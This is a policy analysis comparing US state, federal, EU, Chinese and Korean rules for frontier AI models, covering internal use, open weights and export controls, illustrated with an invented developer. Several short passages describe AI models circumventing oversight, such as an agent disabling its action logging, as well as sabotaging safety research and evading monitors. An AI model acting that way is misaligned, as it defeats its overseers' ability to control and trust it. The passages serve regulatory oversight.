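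From 1 January 2028, SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the act's framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an annual audit, and that SB 315 has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. If a developer first qualifies as large after 1 January 2028, or shortly before, its duty begins 90 days after it qualifies. If the invented developer's revenue first exceeded $500 million in 2027, it would qualify on 1 January 2028 and its duty would begin on 31 March.

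A company must be audited every year, even if it releases nothing. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework, which also covers unreleased models. This makes the audit the strongest check in any of the three state laws on what happens before release, although a company with a weak framework could pass it easily. The auditor also may not learn of a model until months after its release.

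Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the company is based. The firm reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the analysts are right, developers will routinely have to publish a report that now accompanies only a few launches a year.

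### Congress: broad coverage, a ban on deployment

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a Department of Energy programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP for dangers such as loss of control or use as a weapon. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for interstate or foreign commerce, "including by taking steps to initiate a training run". A company could therefore come under the bill while still preparing to train, slightly earlier than under SB 53.

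A covered developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over material on request, which could include source code, training data and model weights. A developer that failed to do so could not deploy its system. Deploying means releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", with no exception for evaluators, so a company that sent its model to an outside laboratory for testing might be deploying it.

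The bill sets no standard that a system must meet in the tests. A developer that had cooperated could still release a model with alarming results, because the department's report would identify risks but not prohibit release. But the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing.

The bill bans only deployment, so Kwon and Casper are right that enforcement of the ban starts at release. The fine of at least $1 million a day can start earlier, because it also applies to a developer that refuses to take part in the programme. If the department asked the invented developer for data on the first day of its 90-day run and the company refused throughout, it would owe at least $90 million before it had a finished model to deploy. The fine would therefore give the government considerable influence during training.

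The latest action listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) is the bill's referral to the Senate's commerce committee on the day it was introduced. A draft of a much broader AI statute from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn includes a title with nearly the same headings as the bill, so the idea may return in another bill.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act's introduction in the House to 23 July 2026. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses almost the same definition of "deploy" as the states and also requires a transparency report at deployment. It fills two gaps in the state laws. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in deployment that makes a new risk assessment necessary. It also lets a developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons postpone publishing the report, as long as the government receives it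 on time.

The bill would also allow the federal government to intervene before release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. None of the three state laws gives an official this power.

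Trahan's summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws that the bill's bar on new state duties targets. On 19 November she published a revised outline that would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes. Bills lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

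No federal statute had therefore displaced the state laws by the start of December 2026, but the administration has had some effect. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Colorado replaced its AI Act before any court had ruled on the department's suit. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with the same 10^26 threshold failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

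### China: services to the public

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and the measures have applied since 15 August 2023. Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such services to the public there.

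The exclusion does not depend on a model's size or abilities. A Chinese company could train the world's largest model and use it throughout its own business without coming under the Measures, although other Chinese laws on data and cybersecurity would still apply. The Measures would cover even a small chatbot if a start-up opened it to the public. Public release is a natural trigger for these rules because they mainly concern what the public sees and how companies treat users and their data. It would be much less suitable for a law about stolen weights or loss of control.

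Once a company offers a public service, some of its duties apply to training it has already done. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully sourced data and base models in pre-training and later training, to respect intellectual property, and to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. A developer that trained a model for internal purposes and later launches it as a chatbot must therefore be able to justify its old training data, much as a provider in the EU must. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes general chatbots.

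### South Korea: a compute threshold for systems that companies provide

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the American laws, it uses a compute threshold, which the implementing decree sets at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training computation. The system must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how serious its risks are. Article 32 requires an "AI business operator" to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of such a system, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

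The act's definition of an AI business operator covers companies that develop AI *and provide it*, and companies that use such AI to offer their own products or services. A company that has only trained a model does not obviously fit either description. South Korea therefore has the same difficulty as the EU, because the duty applies throughout a system's life but falls on a company that the law defines partly by whether it supplies AI.

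The act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The hypothetical developer's model, trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, exceeds the computation threshold. If the company opened its service to Koreans and the model met the decree's other conditions, the company would have to show how it had managed risks throughout the system's life. On a natural reading, that includes the training run in California months earlier.

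## Internal use, between training and release

The hypothetical developer finishes its training run on 29 May 2026. Its engineers start using the model for company work on 28 June, and the public gets access 80 days later, on 16 September. For the first 50 of those days, until the consultancy arrives, no outsider has the kind of access that triggers a transparency report in California. The laws differ widely in how they treat this interval, partly because "internal use" is hard to separate from the training before it and the release after it.

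### Testing, research and internal use

A developer tests a model to find out what it can do, and uses it to get other work done. Staff who ask a saved copy for help with a biological weapon on day 60 are testing it. Researchers who retrain small copies on day 100 to see how refusals form are doing research on the model. Engineers who have it fix bugs in the company's billing software on day 120 are using it internally.

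The distinction between research and operational use breaks down when engineers use the model to build its successor. Kwon and Casper point out that the company describes such a system as doing research, though its function is operational. The engineers may also collect the model's mistakes as training data, so the same session improves the model while the company relies on it, and there may be no clear date on which research ends and operational use begins.

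Researchers also disagree about whether internal use ends at release. Kwon and Casper count a system as internal only if nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a developer, even if customers can use it too. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for models that outsiders cannot use.

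Kwon and Casper's definition stops applying to the hypothetical developer on 17 August, when the consultancy gets access. But the company's coding agent may still launch training runs with permissions no customer has, and the consultancy's access doesn't reduce that risk. The definition from Charnock and colleagues covers this use, although it excludes an unreleased model that only handles payroll. SB 53's internal-use provisions are closer to that definition on this point, because they concern a developer's use of "its frontier models", released or not.

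### How far ahead internal models are

Developers routinely use models before releasing them. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave staff several versions during late training, with "increasingly broad uptake". Anthropic also made substantial use of Opus 4.7 before releasing it, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a non-final version.

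The best evidence on how far internal models are ahead of public ones comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 found an average lead of about two months, according to Pistillo. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models for the study, as Charnock and colleagues explain. The finding covers only February and March 2026, though, and a single model's lead can be much longer, as the GPT-4 case shows.

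The companies also claim to rely heavily on these models. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statements that staff used its Mythos model widely late in its development and saw a fourfold productivity gain on average. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had made training those models more efficient. Companies that sell coding tools benefit from impressive figures, so the exact numbers deserve some scepticism.

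The internal version can also be riskier than the one customers get. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An employee may be able to rewrite the model's instructions, and one model may direct others with little human supervision. Charnock and colleagues worry that a misaligned or compromised model could tamper with safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of later models. The harm could then reach the public through one of those later models.

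### The own-use argument under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, and Pistillo regards its coverage as an open question. The most promising argument depends on the Act's distinction between a *model* and an *AI system*, which is a model combined with the components that let it act, such as an interface, tools and permissions. It runs as follows:

1. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service in the Union, wherever they are established.
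2. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either directly to a "deployer", meaning someone who uses it under their own authority, or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws equate it with making something available.
3. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. A developer that gives a system to its own staff in the Union therefore puts it into service.
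4. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, so giving staff a bare model would not be enough.
5. Companies hardly ever use a bare model for serious work. A coding agent needs access to the company's code and permission to run programs, and adding these makes it a system.
6. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
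7. The duties for general-purpose models therefore begin when staff in the Union first use the system, even if no customer ever does.

Article 2(8) exempts development before launch, but Pistillo reads the exemption as covering only what happens before a model's first use, internal or external. Kwon and Casper accept the same reasoning and conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in real use.

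The argument that internal use can count as placing a model on the market is weakest where it relies on Recital 97 of the EU AI Act. Article 2(1)(a) covers "putting into service" for AI systems but not for models, and a recital cannot add what an article omits. A developer would argue that a model it uses internally is not on any market. The reply is that the recital only explains what "placing on the market" means, and that the Commission's guidelines already accept that some internal processes qualify.

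Pistillo also considers a more direct argument that does not rely on Recital 97. An EU regulation on products linked to deforestation defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use in a company's own business. If the AI Act used the phrase the same way, giving a model to one's own staff could count as placing it on the market. But "placing on the market" and "putting into service" would then mean almost the same thing, and Pistillo rightly finds the argument based on Recital 97 more persuasive.

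The Act's purpose is also an argument for covering internal use. If the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would still cover an in-house system that ran on a weak, specialised model, but not the models most likely to pose systemic risk. However, some of the duties fit internal use badly. Under Article 53, the developer would have to publish a summary of its training data when its own staff started using the model, perhaps months before announcing it. It would also have to give information to firms that build on the model, even if there were none. The duties in Article 55 to assess risks and protect the weights make much more sense for a model that only employees use.

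### The two exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" for scientific research and development alone. A system or model does not qualify if it was built for something else and later used for science, or if it also has another purpose. Recital 25 confirms that other systems used in research remain under the Act, and it treats "product-oriented" research separately.

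The Act defines neither scientific research nor product research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to pilot plants and full-scale production. By analogy, scientific AI research would be small, contained work that does not aim to improve a product.

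The analogy is more useful for judging purpose than scale. As Pistillo concedes, the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and nobody doubts that it is used for science. EU data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work, and a developer would cite it rather than a regulation on chemicals. Purpose is also uncertain, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product.

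Recital 97 itself contains the other exclusion. Obligations for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and the use does not affect people's rights. A model that summarises meetings would probably qualify, while one that ranks job applicants would not.

This exclusion mainly helps companies with models below the systemic-risk class rather than frontier developers. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and the Commission also said in its early answers on the Act that the exclusion does not cover them. A court could still decide that the recital cannot bring a systemic-risk model into the Act if its developer has never put it on a market.

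### Three cases

Suppose the hypothetical developer has an office in Dublin, and on 28 June its engineers there start using a coding agent to build the company's next model. The agent reads the company's code, writes new training software and launches experiments. The company has put a system into service for its own use, so on Pistillo's argument it has placed the model that the agent runs on on the market.

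Article 2(6) does not exempt the developer, because it trained a general-purpose model that it means to sell, and the agent is improving a product. The developer might argue that its model is still in development and so falls under the research exclusion in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, but the engineers are using it to develop a different model. The exclusion for internal processes would not apply either, because the model's training computation is sixteen times the systemic-risk threshold.

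If this is right, the developer must meet its launch duties by 28 June instead of 1 December, when it opens the service to Europeans. It would need an EU representative and a published training summary five months earlier than planned.

**A model built only for interpretability research.** Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Pistillo describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained models similar in design to GPT-2, which was long out of date by then, and forced most of their weights to zero so that the calculations were easier to separate. Researchers built these models to study them and had little prospect of selling them, so Article 2(6) should clearly cover them.

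The result changes if the same researchers use the company's frontier model on the problem, because the company did not develop that model specifically for science, even though their purpose is still scientific. A research-only system built around a general-purpose model is a harder case, because Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption would then cover the system but not the model.

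**Staff in the EU using a system run in the United States.** Suppose the agent runs on servers in Texas and 30 engineers in Dublin connect to it. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret own use "in the Union". The engineers' location is the better test. A chatbot on American servers clearly reaches the EU market when it serves customers in Germany, and a test based on server location would let a company avoid the rule by moving its machines.

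Two further provisions may apply even if that argument fails. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the Union, which could include the Dublin office. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use a system's output there, which could include agents in California writing a research report for the engineers in Dublin to act on. But both provisions concern AI systems, and the Act's heavier rules for systems apply mostly to high-risk uses such as recruitment, so few of them would apply to a coding agent. The model duties would still depend on putting the system into service in the Union.

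A company could therefore try to postpone those duties by giving the new model only to staff in America and keeping staff in Dublin on the public version. If METR's average holds, its European engineers would get the new model about two months after their American colleagues.

### What California and New York ask

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use openly. The relevant duties fall on large frontier developers and have three parts.

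The developer's published framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". For example, a coding agent might switch off the software that records its actions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this wording to growing concern about AI systems that evade their controls. The provision is unusual because it addresses a model's actions against its developer rather than customers' use of the model.

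Both laws also require the framework to cover the review before a developer uses a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper observe that the test could be how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, how deeply the company has built it into other systems, or how much the company relies on its output.

On 1 June, say, 20 researchers at the hypothetical developer try the model. By 28 June, 600 engineers use it every day, and by August the agent runs overnight without supervision. The developer could justify holding the review before any of these steps. Running the agent unsupervised may be the most dangerous step, even though the number of users has not changed. New York's regulator could specify the timing of the review in its rules. In California, developers will in practice set the timing in their own frameworks because, according to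 the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill only requires them to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

The remaining duty is to report to the state. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Under New York's version, the developer reports to the state regulator every three months or on another reasonable schedule they agree on, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Both states keep the summaries confidential.

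The three-month interval is longer than the average lead METR found. If the hypothetical developer sends a summary on 27 June, the day before its engineers start using the model, the next is due on 27 September. By then the public has had the model for eleven days, and the state would have learned more from the transparency report, which anyone can read.

The duty to summarise "any assessment" also applies only if the developer has made one. A developer that follows its framework will have made one, because the framework must cover internal use. Even then, the state receives the developer's conclusions without the evaluation data behind them.

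### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, RAISE and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is still a bill. They found the same three weaknesses in all four.

Examples of *unclear scope* are the undefined word "extensively" and the uncertain line between research and use under the EU Act. Kwon and Casper suggest that a law's coverage could be based on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would still depend on the company's description of these facts. A limit on the computation used to run the model would be easier to check, but it would not distinguish harmless uses, such as correcting spelling, from writing new training code.

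An assessment of an AI system soon goes out of date if the system keeps changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, adding tools and training it on the company's own code. No single change seems important, but by March the system may be able to do things that nobody assessed. Staff may also have made several versions of it for different jobs.

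The EU's Code of Practice handles this better than the state laws because signatories must update their assessments when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance when it gets new tools or more computation per request. But the signatory decides what is material. A company that judges each small change separately could avoid a reassessment for a long time, unless it also measures the total change since its last assessment.

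*Missing information* is the most serious gap, because it undermines the remedies for the other two. An internal model does not generate the complaints, news stories and independent tests that a public model does. An authority often cannot demand information from a company until it knows that the law covers the company, but it needs that information to find out.

Kwon and Casper are not quite consistent about the EU. They say that for internal-only models the authorities mainly see a signatory's general safety framework, because the detailed Model Report is due only when a model is placed on the market. But they also accept that building a model into an internal system places it on the market. If so, the report should be due before staff start using the system. The gap in the EU may then exist because companies and the AI Office don't apply this argument, rather than because of the Code's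 text.

### What developers could disclose

Neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies in much detail what a company should disclose about its internal models. Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, including how the models score on tests of AI research, what share of the company's computation they use, how long they work without human direction, and which employees have access to them.

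Recognising that answers carry costs, Charnock and colleagues give priority to four of the questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how will it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the software that trains its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

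The last question is the most useful addition to what the laws already request, because it produces a number that a regulator can compare across reports. A fall from 80% to 20% would show that humans were losing track of how the company builds its models, even if each quarterly summary called the risk acceptable. The number can mislead, because an expert who approves 200 changes an hour is not reviewing them. This is presumably why the question also covers the method.

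Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. They prefer a regular report to a section in the system card, because a card appears only with a release and may leave out work unrelated to the released model. They also discuss a related proposal in which the length of each report would depend on how much the risk had changed since the last one. A company with nothing new to report could mostly confirm its earlier safety case, a structured argument that its use of the model is safe.

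The main argument against publishing everything is that rivals would read it. If they learned that one company had moved most of its computation to internal research, they could feel pressure to do the same. Details of the company's monitoring could also help an attacker, or the model itself, to evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing short summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted evaluators. This is sensible, but the public would have to rely on whoever reads the private version.

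They admit that outsiders may be unable to verify the reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because their published frameworks leave a written record that could embarrass them later. That is too optimistic for models nobody else can test, because any contradiction with that record might never come to light. An honest report can also omit what the company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could hardly have listed in a summary beforehand.

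## Published weights and the limits of a single release event

The hypothetical developer releases its model to the public on 16 September 2026 and to Europeans on 1 December, both times as a service on machines it controls. Suppose that on 16 March 2027 it uploads the same weights to a public repository. It cannot undo the upload, yet the laws tie most of their release duties to the earlier dates.

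### Whether the upload counts as a release

Under the EU AI Act, the model's "first making available" on the Union market happened on 1 December, when the service opened to Europeans. The March upload is a second route to the same model, which is not a first making available, so the developer owes no new Model Report before it. The European Commission's guidelines do list a model "uploaded for the first time" to a public repository as an example of placing on the market, and the March upload fits those words. But the Commission also says that its examples follow the Act's definitions.

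California's SB 53 reaches a similar result for a different reason. Publishing weights is a deployment, because the definition includes making a model available for "copying". However, a deployment requires a transparency report only if the model is new or substantially modified. By March the model is not new, and its weights are the ones that customers have been using. The filters and monitoring on the developer's servers no longer apply, but they are separate software, so losing them does not modify the model. Someone could argue that a model without its safeguards is substantially modified, but that is a very loose reading of the words.

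New York and Illinois apply much the same test from 1 January 2027. The model came out before either act took effect, so the developer owed neither state a report at launch, and by March the model is no longer new. New York's regulator could close this gap with a rule. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that has not passed, would handle the upload better than the state laws because its definition of a substantial modification covers changes in deployment, and publishing the weights is a clear example of one.

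### Duties that apply to the second step anyway

In the EU, the Commission expects a thorough assessment of systemic risk before "key decisions", and publishing the weights must count as one. Signatories to the Code of Practice also have to keep the Model Report up to date. If the December report relied on filters that block dangerous requests, it is out of date once anyone can run the model without them. The Code's commitment to decide whether the risk is acceptable applies to "making available" a model, and the Act uses that phrase for any supply in the course of business, not only the first. A signatory should therefore make that decision again in March.

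The Californian framework works similarly for a large developer. It must cover the review of risk assessments when the developer decides to deploy a model. Unlike the provision on transparency reports, this requirement is not limited to new models. The developer would have to review its assessments before uploading the weights but would not have to publish the result. The developer also risks breaching the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk if its old transparency report presents user monitoring as a main protection against catastrophe and stays online unchanged.

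SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have gone further. It would have required a risk assessment and safeguards before public release, without limiting them to the first release. The words "for the first time" appear only in the rule about sending the Attorney General a statement within 30 days. A developer would therefore have had a weak argument that the other duties did not apply because its model was already in public use. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would also have applied to the upload, since it was not limited to the first release either.

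The bill also required a developer to re-evaluate its safeguards every year. On its own, this would have been a poor substitute for a check before publication. A developer that finished its yearly review on 1 March 2027 and uploaded the weights two weeks later would not have had to re-evaluate them again for almost a year, and by then thousands of people could have had copies of the weights.

### The EU exemption for open models

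For smaller models, publishing the weights can reduce a developer's duties. Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act exempt providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving information to firms that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. The reasoning is that outsiders can already learn much of what these duties would reveal from the published model. But they can learn little from the weights about the training data or how the developer obtained it, so the provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

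The European Commission sets three conditions.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, and neither does one that requires companies to get separate permission once they exceed a certain number of users. The provider may require credit, or require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. It can verify users' identity for security, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates, for instance by country of origin.

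The provider must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The Commission considers a provider to be charging if the model is free for academic use but paid for commercial use, or if it is available only on the provider's own website and that website requires payment or shows paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. Optional paid support is allowed.

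The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including at least its capabilities, limitations, and types of input and output.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the March upload does not exempt the hypothetical developer's main model, which is at sixteen times the threshold. Its smaller model, which starts below the threshold, could qualify. Suppose the developer sold access to the smaller model from May 2026 and published the weights under a free licence in July. It would have owed the technical documentation in May and could have stopped updating it in July. When the extra reinforcement learning takes the model past 10^25 FLOP on 18 September, the exemption ends that day. The later version counts as the same model, so the developer seems to owe the full set of duties even though the copies downloaded in July predate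 the extra training.

### What a developer can still do once copies are out

The EU's continuing duties do not end with publication, but some of them assume a control that the developer has given up.

| Continuing duty | Still possible after publication | No longer possible |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the documentation, copyright policy and training summary current | All of it, for the developer's own versions | Documenting versions that strangers make |
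| Assess systemic risk | Testing the published weights, including copies with the refusals trained away | Seeing who runs the copies and for what |
| Reduce the risk | Filtering requests on its own service; publishing a safer version | Changing copies that people already hold |
| Protect the weights | Guarding versions it has not published | Protecting the published version |
| Track and report serious incidents | Reporting what it learns from users, the press or the authorities | Finding incidents in its own logs |
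| Withdraw the model if the Commission demands it | Closing its service and its download page | Stopping the copies |

SB 1047 allowed for some of this. It limited incident reports, cybersecurity duties and full shutdown to copies the developer controlled. The yearly statement of compliance was less clear. It was due for as long as the model, or any copy or other derivative that the developer controlled, remained in public use. If the developer had closed its own service while others went on running the weights, it could have argued that only copies it did not control were in use, so it owed no more statements. The Attorney General would have answered that the covered model itself was still in public use.

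In the EU, responsibility for a modified copy can pass to whoever modifies it. The European Commission treats that person or company as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the invented developer's model, a third is about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take a cluster of 50,000 chips a month. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the same cluster two days. The new provider has to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, but its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need only cover the modification.

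The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large today. Training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computation, so the person who does it does not become a provider, and nobody owes a separate risk assessment for the result. The Commission justifies the one-third test on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. That implies the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A developer therefore has to decide, before publishing weights, whether the risk would still be acceptable once someone removes the refusals, because it can do little about the risk afterwards.

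### The export rule that left published weights alone

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule with the opposite design. Most of the framework concerned advanced chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. Training a model did not trigger this requirement, and neither did selling access to it through an API.

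The control covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, counting later fine-tuning, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The bureau presumed it would refuse a licence unless the weights were going to a listed low-risk destination, and companies based in those destinations often did not need one. The bureau did not think any existing model met the definition.

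The rule did not control published weights or any closed model trained with less computation than the most powerful published model, so one company's publication could end the control on another company's model. If a rival had published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the rule would immediately have stopped covering the hypothetical developer's closed model, which was trained with 1.6 × 10^26. The rule also excluded a closed model built on published weights if the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

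Under the rule, the developer would have needed a licence to put its closed model on the servers of a bank based outside the low-risk destinations, and could have expected a refusal. It could have sold the bank access to the same model through an API without a licence. It could also have published the weights, making them available to the bank and to every military the rule was meant to keep them from.

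The bureau worried that thieves could copy stolen weights and immediately send them anywhere in the world, so it wanted to know where companies stored the strongest closed models. It also said that it generally did not require a licence for open weights, and that it meant to address only "the starkest risks". Exempting open weights is defensible as long as the published models are well behind the closed ones, because an adversary then gains little from downloading them, but it would be much harder to defend if a developer published the strongest model in the world.

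The contrast is sharpest in the conditions for data centres. Companies could apply for a special status that let them receive large numbers of chips without separate licences. In return, they needed the bureau's authorisation to train a covered model outside the low-risk destinations, one of the few American restrictions on training itself. They also had to keep covered weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave any interface that led to them. However, under the "Exemption for Intentional Publication" in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), none of these conditions prevented a company from deliberately publishing its weights.

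The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The department told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, but the law firm Baker McKenzie later noted that the regulations themselves had not changed, because the department had not published a formal notice. In March 2026 the bureau withdrew a final rule that it had sent to the White House for review, and *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) links that text to the planned repeal. At that point, companies therefore still faced a rule that the government had said it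 was rescinding but had not formally removed.

### When an open developer holds one model back

NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed in 2024 that developers such as Meta, Google and Mistral had released open-weight models, though not always their most advanced ones. Holding a model back changes a developer's legal position in ways it may not expect.

In the EU, a developer that usually publishes the weights of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP loses the open-source exemption for any such model it sells only as a hosted service. It must then write documentation that its open models did not require and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. Above that threshold, a developer has the same duties whether it sells access or publishes the weights, but withholding the weights makes the duties to reduce risk and protect the model much easier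 to carry out.

In California, whether a large developer publishes or withholds a model's weights mainly affects its security obligations. If a company publishes each model soon after training, theft of the weights matters only for a short period. If it withholds one, its framework must describe how it protects the weights for as long as they stay unreleased, possibly for years, and it must follow that framework. It may have to build defences that its closed competitors already have.

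Under the export rule, the decision to withhold the model's weights would have brought the model under control. Suppose a developer had published the strongest model whose weights were available anywhere, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but withheld its successor, trained with 1.6 × 10^26, because tests showed that the successor could help people make weapons. The developer might have needed a licence to send the successor's weights to a foreign laboratory for further safety tests. It would not have needed one if it had ignored the test results and published the weights.

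## How regulators learn of unreleased models and of incidents before release

A model used only by its developer's engineers draws no complaints or outside tests, so regulators depend on the company, its staff, or an accident that someone outside notices. Besides the EU's notice of planned training, laws in force or soon to take effect give regulators six ways to learn of unreleased models and incidents.

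### What the company must volunteer

New York's registration rule, which starts on 1 January 2027, can alert the regulator to companies it has never heard of, provided they comply. The filing describes the company and not its models, but only frontier developers have to file, so the regulator can infer that a frontier model exists or is on the way. The regulator already knows this about OpenAI and Google, but it would learn something new from the filing of a trading firm that had trained a frontier model for its own use and never mentioned it. The filing would not reveal the firm's second or third model, and the regulator has no list of training runs that would help it find firms that never file.

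The summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services also do not depend on the state already knowing about a model, provided that the developer has assessed it. However, the office may show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, it may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the act. He would have a good argument that enforcement counts as a need to know, but he would first need a reason to ask for the summaries.

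SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a model trained for a federal agency under secrecy terms could be left out of the summaries entirely.

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could reveal a model that state regulators don't know about. But the company hires the auditor and decides what to show first, so an auditor who doesn't ask for a list of training runs could miss a model that only a small team uses. New York dropped a similar requirement before its law became final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

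### Employees who speak up

A whistleblower can tell the authorities about a model that a company is hiding. SB 53 bars frontier developers of any size from retaliating against a "covered employee" who gives information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

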